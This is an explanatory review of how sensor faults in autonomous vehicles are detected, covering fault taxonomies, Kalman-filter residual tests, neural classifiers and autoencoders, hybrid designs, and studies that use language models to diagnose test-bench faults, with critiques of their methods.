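# Deep learning for fault detection in autonomous vehicles: sensor anomalies, safety validation and the problem of rare faults

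## What counts as a sensor fault, and what does detecting one involve?

Autonomous vehicles use sensors and computers to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. The sensors can break, slip out of alignment, or have their view blocked by glare, fog or dirt, and the computers then act on wrong data. Fault detection means noticing such a problem while the vehicle is driving, early enough to switch to another sensor, slow down or stop. Engineers have long detected faults in aircraft and factories with physical models and fixed limits. For road vehicles, they increasingly use deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from recorded data what normal or faulty signals look like.

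### What the sensors measure

*A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) divides a vehicle's sensors into external ones, which measure the surroundings, and internal ones, which measure the vehicle's own position and motion.

Cameras, lidar and radar are the main external sensors. A camera records how much light falls on each pixel. Its images show whether a traffic light is red or green, but a single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from cues such as the apparent size of a car. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) warn in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* that this inference can be wrong without any outward sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. The distance is half the echo time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds puts the object 60 metres away. Many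 echoes form a three-dimensional "point cloud". Rain and fog scatter the laser light, which leaves fewer points in the cloud. Radar times radio echoes instead, and the frequency shift of an echo also gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but its picture is coarse, and echoes that bounce off walls or barriers can produce ghost objects where the road is empty.

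Among the internal sensors, a satellite positioning receiver, such as a GPS receiver, calculates its position from its distances to at least four satellites. Under open sky, a standard receiver is accurate to within 2 to 5 metres. Between tall buildings, reflected signals travel further than direct ones and add errors of metres to tens of metres, and these signals often still pass the usual quality checks. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation 100 to 1,000 times a second, which lets the vehicle track its motion when satellite signals drop out. Its errors accumulate, so a constant acceleration error of only 0.01 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 18 metres after a minute. Wheel-speed sensors measure how fast the wheels turn, so the vehicle's speed estimate is wrong when a wheel slips on ice or a worn tyre has a smaller radius than the software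 assumes.

Perception software turns all these data into a description of the road, other vehicles and people. A localisation module estimates the vehicle's position. Prediction software forecasts what other road users will do, planning software chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

A small sensor fault can cause errors in perception, tracking and planning. Iqbal and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a front camera has rotated by one degree relative to the lidar. At a distance of 100 metres, the two sensors then place the same object 1.75 metres apart. Perception pairs a pedestrian in the image with the wrong lidar points, and the tracking software reports a position that is wrong but looks precise. The planner then accepts a gap in traffic that is more dangerous than its calculations show. Timing errors have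 a similar effect. At 30 metres per second, a 10-millisecond offset between two sensors shifts objects by 0.3 metres.

### Fault, error and failure

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is the discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure, which may follow, is the loss of an intended behaviour. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply these definitions to external sensors. In the camera example, the one-degree rotation is the fault and the 1.75-metre discrepancy is the error. A failure occurs if the vehicle can no longer keep clear of the pedestrian.

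A sensor fault does not always produce an error immediately. A speed sensor stuck at 20 metres per second gives correct readings for as long as the car holds that speed.

Researchers use "fault" and "failure" inconsistently. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a failure as a severe fault, whereas ISO 26262 defines it as a consequence of a fault. Matos and colleagues distinguish failures from limitations. For example, an ultrasonic parking sensor with a range of 2 metres has not failed when it misses an object 100 metres away. Possenti and colleagues count fog and glare as faults, and acknowledge that this is broader than the ISO definition. "Degradation" is a clearer term for those cases, in which outside conditions reduce a sensor's performance but no part is broken.

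Zhao and colleagues split fault diagnosis into three tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation locates the faulty component, and identification determines the fault's type, severity or cause. Suppose the four wheel-speed sensors no longer agree. Noticing the disagreement is detection, tracing it to the front left wheel is isolation, and finding that the sensor there has been stuck at one value for three seconds is identification. Isolation and identification can be hard because one symptom can have several causes. A wheel-speed reading may drop to zero because the sensor has failed or because the wheel has locked, and the two call for quite different responses.

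### What faults look like in the signal

Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe the classic fault patterns, including bias, stuck values, drift, noise, spikes and saturation. Vehicle faults also include dropout and delay, which matter because vehicles depend on data arriving on time. The table below shows how each fault would affect the readings of a speed sensor on a car that accelerates steadily from 20 to 25 metres per second over ten seconds. The true speed at time t is x(t), and the numbers are illustrative.

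| Pattern | Sensor reading | What the speed sensor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | a constant c | 20 throughout |
| Bias | x(t) + b | 1 too high throughout: 21 rising to 26 |
| Drift | x(t) + an error that grows | correct at first, then 0.1 further off each second: 20 rising to 26 |
| Noise | x(t) + unusually large random variation | scattered by 2 either side of the truth |
| Spike | x(t) with brief jumps | correct apart from momentary readings of 60 |
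| Saturation | x(t) up to a ceiling | correct up to 22, then flat at 22 |
| Dropout | no reading | gaps in the stream |
| Delay | x(t − d) | correct but half a second late, so 0.25 too low |

Some of these faults are easy to confuse. After ten seconds the biased sensor and the drifting one both read 26, and only their earlier readings distinguish them. The delayed signal looks like a small bias until the car stops accelerating and the error disappears.

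Cameras, lidar and radar have their own versions of these faults. A frozen camera keeps delivering its last good image, which looks normal in isolation. Possenti and colleagues model delays of one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera that takes ten frames a second. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds. Whether a late frame counts as delayed or dropped depends on the software that receives it. *FaultGene* (2026), a method for testing driving systems by injecting faults, counts a frame as dropped if it arrives later than the perception model can tolerate.

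How visible a fault is also depends on which signals are monitored. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) describes faults that researchers injected into ordinary automotive signals, including the accelerator pedal sensor's. A stuck pedal signal showed up directly as a constant value. When data packets from the same sensor went missing for less than three seconds, the effect was not directly visible in vehicle speed or engine speed, which kept fluctuating. A monitor that tracks only the whole vehicle's behavior would miss such a gap, so it has to check the sensor's signal as well.

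### Where the faults come from

The same pattern can have very different causes. Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar and radar faults by root cause into five categories, including hardware, environmental and calibration faults. Hardware faults are physical damage, ageing or electrical malfunction in the sensor. For example, a lidar's laser diode can wear out and emit too little light to reach distant objects. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, as when mud on the protective window leaves a blind patch. Calibration faults are wrong values for a sensor's alignment or internal settings, and the standard example is vibration that shifts a camera relative to the lidar.

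In this scheme, software faults occur in the sensor's own firmware or driver, and exclude mistakes by the perception networks that later process the data. A crashed driver, for example, can stop the data until the driver is restarted. The remaining category, synergistic faults, covers combinations whose joint effect differs from that of either part alone. For example, a small crack in a camera lens lets in moisture, which condenses around the crack and scatters light in a pattern that keeps changing.

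Because the root cause decides a fault's category, one physical influence can appear in two categories. Heat can cause a hardware fault by deforming a radar's packaging, or a calibration fault by slowly shifting its angular measurements. Possenti and colleagues also distinguish permanent faults from intermittent ones, which come and go, and transient ones, which pass. A detector needs a longer stretch of data to catch a slow calibration drift than a missing frame.

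The taxonomy is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often, because it draws on a review of published studies and has no counts from vehicles in service. Those studies cover faults unevenly, with little research on radar hardware faults, for instance. The synergistic entries combine single faults on paper, so they are plausible rather than observed. The taxonomy does not cover satellite receivers, inertial units or wheel sensors. Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit that injects the listed faults into recorded driving data.

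### A broken camera and a blinded one

A camera with a dead image sensor and a camera facing a low sun may both deliver a useless picture. The first has a malfunctioning part, while in the second every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

Two standards cover the two cases because they call for different engineering. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, which engineers can reduce with more reliable parts, backups and self-tests. Those measures don't help against glare, which would affect an identical new camera just as badly. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from this kind of insufficiency, which may require a different mix of sensors or a limit on when and where the vehicle drives itself. Possenti and colleagues place most hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental ones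 under ISO 21448. However, the cracked lens with condensation involves both standards, and a misalignment due to ageing could fall under either. Deliberate attacks, such as fake satellite signals that send a vehicle off course, fall under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity.

For a monitor on the road, the distinction between glare and a dead image sensor matters most after the alarm, because the glare may be gone after the next bend but the sensor will not recover.

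### Redundancy: two sensors, or three

The oldest way to catch a faulty sensor is to measure the same thing more than once. If one speed sensor reads 20 and another reads 25, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. If a third sensor reads 20, the 25 is probably wrong. Two sensors are therefore enough to detect a fault, and three are often enough to isolate it. Satellite receivers use the same principle. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position, a fifth makes it possible to detect an inconsistency, and a sixth can show which signal to discard.

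Jombo and colleagues note that extra sensors cost money and complicate the control system. A cheaper option is to calculate what a second sensor would measure. For example, software can add up the inertial unit's acceleration over a few seconds to predict how much the wheel speed should have changed, then compare the prediction with the change in the wheel-speed reading.

Voting fails when sensors go wrong together. In dense fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss an obstacle that the radar detects, and would then outvote the one correct sensor. Designers therefore prefer backups that work differently. Matos and colleagues cite BMW's automated driving system, whose three channels share no hardware, software, algorithms or sensors. Even so, Possenti and colleagues argue that redundancy alone may not be enough for software, calibration and synergistic faults. Miscalibration is the clearest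 example, because each sensor appears to work correctly by itself and the fault lies only in the relation between them.

### Scores, thresholds and delay

Most detectors reduce the data to an anomaly score, a number that rises as the data become more unusual. The score often comes from a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading a model predicts. Without a fault, the residual should stay near zero, but noise, disturbances and model errors keep it from being exactly zero. The detector therefore raises an alarm only when the score passes a threshold.

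If the speed sensor from the table is compared with an accurate reference and the alarm threshold is 0.5 metres per second, the biased sensor triggers an alarm at once. The stuck sensor takes a second, because the car has to gain 0.5 metres per second before the error is large enough, and the drifting sensor takes five seconds. The time from the start of a fault to the alarm is called the detection latency. The delayed signal never triggers an alarm, because its error is only 0.25 metres per second.

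Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch it but cause more false alarms. The false alarm rate is how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its unit matters because a low rate per window can still mean many false alarms per hour. A detector that checks ten windows of data per second and is wrong on one healthy window in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can remove many of these by requiring several suspicious windows in a row before the alarm sounds, but this increases the latency.

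### Who is left to notice

The importance of fault detection depends on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the system helps with steering, speed or both, and a person must supervise at all times. At Levels 3 to 5 (automated driving), the system performs the complete driving task while active. A Level 3 system can still prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback within set conditions, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

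With driver assistance, an attentive driver may notice the car drifting out of its lane even if no monitor detects it. At Levels 4 and 5, no driver is responsible for watching, so the vehicle has to monitor its own sensors. *Proprioceptive Sensors’ Fault Tolerant Control Strategy for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a paper on faults in internal sensors, starts from this requirement.

### Why neural networks

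A simple rule can detect a stuck wheel-speed sensor by raising an alarm if the reading stays constant while the inertial unit measures acceleration. No comparable rule exists for a camera. The camera used to make the recordings in Possenti and colleagues' work takes ten images of about five million pixels each, or some 50 million pixel values, every second. Fog, a dirty lens and the back of a grey lorry can all leave an image with little contrast, and no threshold on brightness or contrast reliably tells them apart. According to Zhao and colleagues, deep networks are widely used in this field because they can learn such complicated relationships from data, without an explicit model of the system.

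However, the networks need large amounts of historical data and heavy computation. Zhao and colleagues observe that many detectors can report an anomaly but give technicians no idea what it means. Viktor (2026), in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, cautions that low confidence scores from a perception network do not always mean a sensor has failed, and calls for separate checks on residuals, calibration and agreement between sensors. Possenti and colleagues find that public recordings with labelled sensor anomalies are scarce for anything other than bad weather, so broken hardware, miscalibration and firmware faults have the fewest real examples to learn from.

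## How does a neural network find a fault in speed, position and motion signals?

The standard check on a speed or position signal compares a residual with a threshold, a method older than deep learning. Neural detectors keep much of this procedure and learn parts of it from data. Several also share its main weakness, which is difficulty detecting faults that grow slowly.

### Predict, compare, test

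A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of quantities such as a vehicle's position and speed. At every time step it predicts the next value from a model of motion, then compares the prediction with the new sensor reading. The difference between them is called the residual. The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction of the residual, called the gain, which depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. Suppose a filter tracks speed, its prediction errors have a variance (average squared error) of 0.018, and the sensor noise has a variance of 0.072. The residual then has a variance of 0.018 + 0.072 = 0.09, and the gain is 0.018/0.09 = 0.2, so the filter moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards the reading.

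The usual alarm for such a filter is the chi-squared test, which divides the squared residual by its variance:

score = (reading − prediction)² / residual variance

If the filter predicts 20.0 metres per second and the sensor reports 20.9, the score is 0.81/0.09 = 9. When the sensor is healthy, the motion model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, the score exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of readings. With 6.63 as the threshold, a reading of 20.9 raises an alarm, while a reading of 20.7 scores 5.4 and does not.

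The test can also combine several signals. Suppose the satellite receiver's position is 6 metres from the prediction, with a residual variance of 4, and the speed reading is off by 0.3 metres per second, with a residual variance of 0.09. The position contributes 36/4 = 9 and the speed 0.09/0.09 = 1. If the two errors are independent, the total is 10, which exceeds the 1% threshold of 9.21 for two signals. If the errors are correlated, the filter replaces the separate variances with a matrix that also describes how the errors vary together.

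At ten readings a second, a 1% threshold would produce six false alarms a minute, so a car needs a stricter one.

How a system handles a reading after testing it matters as much as the alarm. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020) describes a filter that replaces any reading that fails the test with the prediction. A reading that passes goes into the estimate, so the 20.7 in the example would pull the estimate up to 20.14, whether or not the sensor was healthy.

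### Why a slow drift can escape

The drifting speed sensor in the table of fault patterns has an error that grows by 0.1 metres per second every second, or 0.01 per reading. If the car holds a steady 20 metres per second, the first bad reading is 20.01. That is far too close to the prediction to raise an alarm, so the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the reading. The next reading is 20.02, and the same thing happens.

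The residual stops growing once each correction is as large as each new step of the drift. At that point 0.2 × residual = 0.01, so the residual settles at 0.05 metres per second. This adds 0.0025/0.09, or about 0.03, to the score. After a minute the sensor reads 26, the filter estimates 25.95, and the alarm has sounded no more often than for a healthy sensor. The drift would have to be fifteen times faster, about 1.5 metres per second every second, to push the average residual past the threshold.

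The filter has this problem because its prediction comes from the same sensor's earlier readings. A detector that compares the sensor with an accurate independent reference avoids it. An attacker can exploit this weakness. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone who injects false data can stay within the error margins that a system tolerates and increase the falsification step by step.

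Averaging the residuals makes a drift easier to detect but delays detection. Random noise mostly cancels out in the average because it pushes the residual both up and down, while a drift always pushes it the same way. In the example, single residuals scatter by about 0.3 around zero, but the average of 324 of them scatters by only about 0.017, so a steady 0.05 would stand out clearly. However, 324 readings take 32 seconds, and by then the sensor is more than 3 metres per second off.

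A lower gain also helps, because the filter follows the sensor more slowly and the residual grows larger. However, the filter is then slower to accept a real change of speed that its model did not predict. Wang and colleagues warn that if the car ahead brakes hard and the detector dismisses the sudden change as a faulty reading, the vehicle may not react in time.

They address this by improving the prediction. Each vehicle they study receives by radio the position and speed of the vehicle in front. A car-following model, a formula for how a driver or cruise control reacts to the gap ahead, predicts the follower's speed from the leader's, so a fault in the follower's own speed sensor no longer determines the whole prediction.

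The leader's data arrive late, however. The chi-squared test assumes that residuals average zero when every sensor is healthy, but they do not if the filter ignores how much the speed has changed during the delay. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed threshold with a one-class support vector machine, an older machine-learning method that draws a boundary around examples of healthy residuals.

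The researchers took 600 seconds of speed data from a real test vehicle in a US Department of Transportation trial in Michigan, using 400 seconds for training and 200 for testing, and added sudden jumps, noise, bias and gradual drift. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random anomalous reading scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). On the subtlest anomalies with no delay, the plain filter with the chi-squared test reached 0.73. Adding the car-following model raised this to 0.92, and adding the learned boundary raised it to 0.94. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the three figures were 0.72, 0.89 and 0.89.

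So most of the gain came from the better prediction and very little from the learned boundary. The gain is probably overstated, though, because only the leader's speed was real. The researchers calculated the follower's motion with the same car-following formula that their filter used, so the filter had an almost exact model of the "driver" it was checking. A sequel, *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020), went back to the chi-squared test. It added the speed change during the delay to the quantities that the filter estimates, which lets the filter correct the bias itself.

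### Learning from labelled faults

Neural networks can work without the motion model. The most direct design is a classifier, which takes a stretch of recent readings and outputs a label such as "healthy", "drift" or "spike". Engineers have to train it on many labelled examples of each condition, including the faults.

The input is a window, for instance the last 240 readings of three signals. A convolutional network slides small filters along the window. Each filter multiplies a few neighbouring readings by weights and adds the results. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 outputs the change from one reading to the next, so the readings 20, 20, 60, 20 become 0, 40, −40, the pattern of a spike. The network learns useful weights during training, and later layers combine the outputs of many filters into longer patterns. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network instead reads the window one step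 at a time and carries a memory forward, with learned gates that control how much of the memory it keeps.

The final layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. For example, 0 for healthy, 2 for drift and 1 for spike become 9%, 67% and 24%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, here 0.41 if the window contains a drift and 2.4 if it is healthy. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss smaller. On the road, the fault probability serves as the anomaly score, and the alarm sounds when this score passes a threshold or when a fault class has the highest probability.

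Softmax probabilities add up to one across the classes in the training data, with no output for any other fault. A classifier that was never trained on delayed signals will therefore label one as a drift, a spike or a healthy window, and it can give that wrong label a high probability.

*Multi-Sensor Fault Detection, Identification, Isolation and Health Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Safavi, Safavi and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known classifier of this kind. The researchers used three signals from A2D2, a public driving dataset from the carmaker Audi: accelerator pedal, steering wheel angle and brake pressure. These are the same sort of data as speed and position signals, a few numbers recorded 100 times a second. The recordings total about 35 minutes of driving. The researchers trained the classifier on data from one city, tuned it on a second and tested it on a third, Munich.

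All the faults were artificial. Safavi and colleagues cut the recordings into 2.4-second windows and injected faults into one, two or all three signals. The four fault types were drift, spikes, bursts of strong noise, and "hard-over" faults, in which the signal jumps beyond its measurable range.

A compact network with three convolutional layers then labelled each window healthy or faulty. It was right in 99.84% of 8,990 test windows, making about 14 mistakes. A support vector machine reached 98.55%, or about 130 mistakes. Most of the test windows were faulty, however, so a program that always answered "faulty" would have scored 96.6%.

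Identifying the type of fault was harder than detecting that one had occurred. A second network did this using ten summary statistics per signal, such as the difference between the highest and lowest value. It recognised hard-over and spike faults every time, but identified drift correctly in only 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the sensor. The short window may be part of the reason, since a drift that develops over a minute barely changes the signal in 2.4 seconds. Drift in the accelerator pedal signal may also be hard to distinguish from the slow changes that occur in normal driving.

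Safavi and colleagues also tried to predict sensor faults. They subtracted the network's "faulty" score from its "healthy" score to get a health index, which falls below zero when a sensor fails, and trained another network to forecast the index two minutes ahead from the previous four minutes. Because nobody had recordings of these sensors wearing out, they simulated the wear too, increasing fault strength along straight, exponential or wavy curves. The forecasts show that a network can continue such curves, but not whether real sensors decline this way.

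In *Anomaly Detection in Automated Vehicles Using Multistage Attention-based Convolutional Neural Network*, Javed, Usman and colleagues combine convolutional and LSTM layers with attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others.

### Learning from healthy driving only

Real faults are rare and healthy recordings are plentiful, so it is attractive to train on healthy data alone. An autoencoder does this with two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a window of normal signals into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the window from that list. The training loss is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between input and output. The same error later serves as the anomaly score. To set the threshold, engineers run the autoencoder on healthy recordings that it did not train on and pick a value that almost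 none of the scores exceed.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose each window holds two numbers, the change in speed over two seconds measured by the wheel sensor and the same change measured by the inertial unit. In healthy driving the two are nearly equal, so one number is enough to store both, and the best simple reconstruction is their average. A healthy window of 1.0 and 0.9 is reconstructed as 0.95 and 0.95, with a mean squared error of 0.0025. If the wheel sensor is stuck while the car accelerates, the window is 0 and 1.0. It is reconstructed as 0.5 and 0.5, and the error is 0.25, a hundred times larger.

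If the same autoencoder can store two numbers, it can copy any input perfectly, including the faulty one, and the error is zero. Large autoencoders can have the same problem. *A Physics-Aware Attention LSTM Autoencoder for Early Fault Diagnosis of Battery Systems* (2025) shows a battery voltage reading that stayed at about 186 volts when it should have changed with the load. A purely data-driven model reproduced the flat line so well that the fault went unnoticed. In the same tests, a plain LSTM autoencoder caught only 12% of the faults. Adding physical relations between the signals raised this to 30%, which is still poor.

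With a small bottleneck, engineers also no longer have to choose by hand which features of a signal to monitor, such as its mean and variance. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of aircraft engines, uses the compressed representation instead, because hand-picked features can miss the patterns most distinctive of a fault.

Among neural networks, a forecaster is the closest to a Kalman filter. It reads the recent past and predicts the next value, and it is trained to minimise the squared prediction error. Suppose a car is accelerating and the network, having read the last five seconds of speed and acceleration, predicts 20.6 metres per second, but the sensor is stuck at 20.0. The squared error is 0.36. If the error on healthy data has a variance of 0.0225, the score is 0.36/0.0225 = 16. A forecaster can capture driving that a simple motion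 model does not, but it can still miss a slow drift, because the drifting readings become part of the input for the next forecast. Including an independent signal such as acceleration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a speed drift of 0.1 metres per second every second looks the same as a small bias in the accelerometer.

The table compares how the designs handle a fault type that was absent from their training data.

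| Design | Training data | Anomaly score | Response to an unknown fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | none, but needs a motion model and noise levels | squared residual divided by its variance | alarm if the reading departs abruptly from the prediction |
| Classifier | healthy windows and labelled faults | probability of a fault class | one of the known labels, possibly "healthy" |
| Autoencoder | healthy windows | reconstruction error | alarm if the network reconstructs it badly, without a name |
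| Forecaster | healthy windows | prediction error | alarm if the reading is hard to predict, without a name |

Training on healthy data alone therefore gives a better chance of catching unexpected faults. It also causes false alarms when driving is healthy but unusual, such as during an emergency stop if the training recordings contained none. Normal behaviour also changes over the life of a car. Moriano and colleagues review 65 papers on detectors that adapt to such changes by continuing to learn. However, a detector that keeps learning can absorb a slow drift as the Kalman filter does, and so miss the fault.

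### Joining a network to a filter

A hybrid detector uses a neural network for patterns that are hard to write down and a Kalman filter for the physics. Van Wyk and colleagues (2019) combined a convolutional network with a Kalman filter and a chi-squared test, and reported that the combination detected anomalies and identified their source better than either part alone. The network processes readings from several sensors at once, while the filter tracks the vehicle's state over time. Because the network is a classifier, it needs labelled faults for training. The filter does not, and it can still catch an abrupt fault of an unfamiliar type.

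Rahman, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2024) criticise this design in *CAV-AD* because the two parts depend on each other. If the network misses an anomaly, the filter may also perform poorly. That fits the arithmetic above, in which every accepted reading shifts the estimate used to judge the next one.

CAV-AD is a hybrid that uses a convolutional network to decide whether a window of readings is normal. A Kalman filter for each sensor then shows which one is at fault by predicting its next reading and checking the difference against a threshold. The network runs convolutional filters of many lengths side by side, from a single reading up to half the window, because a spike is visible in two neighbouring readings but a drift only in a long stretch.

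Before these steps, a simple rule multiplies any reading that jumps by more than a set amount, or that is identical to the next one, to make faults easier to see. On data from the same Michigan trial, with injected jumps and constant values, CAV-AD averaged 98% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of faults that are caught. When most data are healthy, F1 is more informative than accuracy because correct "normal" labels do not raise it.

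The simple rule may account for much of the performance, because it already picks out jumps and frozen values, the two anomalies those averages cover. The best setting for the jump size can depend on which type of anomaly a dataset contains, and that information would not be available on the road. A steady speed on cruise control could also trigger the rule if the sensor rounds its output. Rahman and colleagues assume that only one sensor is wrong at a time.

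Not all scores are in the high nineties. *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems*, a project that used simulated GPS, lidar and radar, reached 70% accuracy, which its developers considered too low for use in vehicles.

### Diagnosing test-bench recordings

In 2026, a group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany published a series of studies on using neural networks to find faults in recordings from pre-production tests, rather than in cars on the road. In these tests, known as hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a car's real control unit to a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle in real time. A person can drive this virtual car with pedals and a steering wheel while software injects faults into the signals. The networks sort through the recordings afterwards because the tests produce more than anyone can read.

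Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026), in *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*, combined convolutional layers with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. At each step a GRU updates its memory h by the rule

new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × candidate

where the candidate is a proposed new memory calculated from the latest input, and z is a number between 0 and 1. The Kalman filter's update has the same shape, with the gain in place of z. The filter calculates its gain from the noise levels, while the GRU learns from data how to set z at each step.

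The hybrid network received 24 signals from a simulated petrol car. One version identified whether the fault was in the accelerator pedal sensor, the steering angle sensor, the engine speed sensor or two of them. Another identified the type of fault: noise, a wrong scale factor, an offset or two of these. The hybrid was 97.4% accurate for location, compared with 74.5% for a GRU alone, 57.7% for an LSTM and 43.1% for a plain recurrent network. For type, it was 97.2% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the GRU, again the best baseline. The location version took more than six hours to train, while the GRU took 23 minutes.

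Some of the hybrid's large lead over the baselines may come from how the networks were tuned and tested. Abboush and colleagues searched systematically for good settings for their own network but mention no such search for the others. They also cut the recordings into windows before dividing them into training and test data. In the fault-location task, neighbouring windows shared 490 of their 500 readings, so the test set may have contained near copies of training windows.

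The "explainable" part of the approach estimates how much each signal contributed to a diagnosis. One of the methods, integrated gradients, gradually changes a neutral input, such as all zeros, into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each signal along the way. The researchers kept the ten highest-ranked signals and retrained the network. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%, and training time fell by three quarters. None of the ten signals comes from the three sensors with the injected faults. They are quantities such as engine power, fuel injection and throttle position, so the network located the faults by their effects elsewhere in the car. That is useful to an engineer on a test bench, but the ranking does not point to the broken part.

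### Language models that name the fault

Two further studies from the same group use large language models, which can explain a diagnosis in words. In *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026), a denoising autoencoder detects the faults, not the language model. The autoencoder trains on healthy signals with random noise added and has to return the clean version, so copying the input works badly. It achieved F1 scores of 0.97 on a petrol car and 0.98 on an electric one. On the petrol car it caught 99% of the faulty data, and 6% of its alarms were false.

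A program then summarises each suspicious five-second window as text, listing which signals changed and by how much compared with a healthy recording of the same drive. The language model reads the summary and a list of possible faults, and returns a fault, a confidence value and a short explanation. Its weights stay fixed.

Without examples in the prompt, the best of five small models named the correct fault in only 53% of the petrol-car windows and 45% of the electric-car ones. With a few labelled examples, the best small models reached 79% and 96%. Larger models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, got between 69% and 73% right on non-urban drives, which included pedal, brake, throttle, steering and engine speed faults. Several made no mistakes on the highway and urban drives, but the highway drives had only three fault types to choose from and the urban drives two. Abboush and colleagues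 conclude that the prompt matters more than model size.

However, the examples came from the same test runs as the questions, separated by only five seconds, so the model had often just been shown the same fault at the same strength. The test therefore measures how well the model recognises a fault it has already seen, and is much weaker evidence of how well it would identify one in a new drive. The method also relies on a healthy recording of the identical drive, which can be made on a test bench but not on the road. Because "healthy" was not an allowed answer, the language model would have to assign a fault to each of the autoencoder's false alarms. The researchers say that three to seven seconds per window suits offline use, and that they have not yet tested the approach on road data.

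The second study, *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026), trains the language models instead of prompting them with examples. An automatic check first picks out recordings in which the car broke a safety requirement, such as the rule that engine speed must not exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for longer than half a second. The program then converts ten-second windows of those recordings into text, listing the mean, range and largest jump of each signal and the correlations between signals such as throttle and torque. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and fits only small additional matrices, so one inexpensive graphics card is enough.

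The test used 38 recordings with six kinds of fault. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, each labelled 31 correctly, or 81.6%. Qwen2.5 labelled 29 correctly. Mistral 7B labelled only 4 correctly, fewer than expected from random guessing, because it gave nearly every recording the same label. The researchers suspect a problem in training or in the format of its answers. With so few recordings, 31 out of 38 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 91%, so the ranking of the three working models means little. Those three had the most trouble distinguishing noise from offset in the accelerator pedal signal, probably because the short text summary discards the detail that would separate them.

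Whether language models are better than ordinary networks at this task is still open, because neither study reports a conventional network trained and tested on the same recordings. The nearest comparisons come from different data:

| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with GRU | locate one of three faulty sensors, or a pair | 97.4% accuracy |
| LSTM with random forest (earlier work by the same group) | identify simultaneous faults in noisy data | 99.4% accuracy |
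| Autoencoder, then a prompted language model | name the fault, with examples from the same run | 65% to 100% accuracy for the larger models, depending on the model and the drive |
| Fine-tuned language model | name one of six faults | 81.6% accuracy at best |

The conventional networks did better on these numbers, although the tasks differ and the networks may have been tested under easier conditions. The language models were also small or mid-sized open models, the oldest from 2023, and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The language models' practical advantage would be a written explanation that an engineer can check against the signals, but the fine-tuning study did not measure this because the researchers had the models return only a label during the tests.

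## How does a vehicle notice that a camera, lidar or radar is degraded?

Monitors for cameras, lidar and radar look for signs of trouble in a sensor's own data, such as a blurred patch in an image or a gap in a point cloud. They do this because no simple formula predicts the next camera image, whereas a Kalman filter can predict the next speed reading from the last few. Miscalibration leaves a sensor's data looking normal, so detecting it requires comparing the data with another sensor's or with the vehicle's motion.

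### Dirty, foggy and frozen cameras

Mud on a camera lens may be harmless if it covers the sky but dangerous if it covers the lane ahead. Detectors for dirt, which researchers call "soiling", therefore label regions of the image rather than the image as a whole. *WoodScape* (2019), a set of recordings from four fisheye cameras around a car, was the first public dataset with a soiling task. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) reports a score of 84.5% for a small network on that task.

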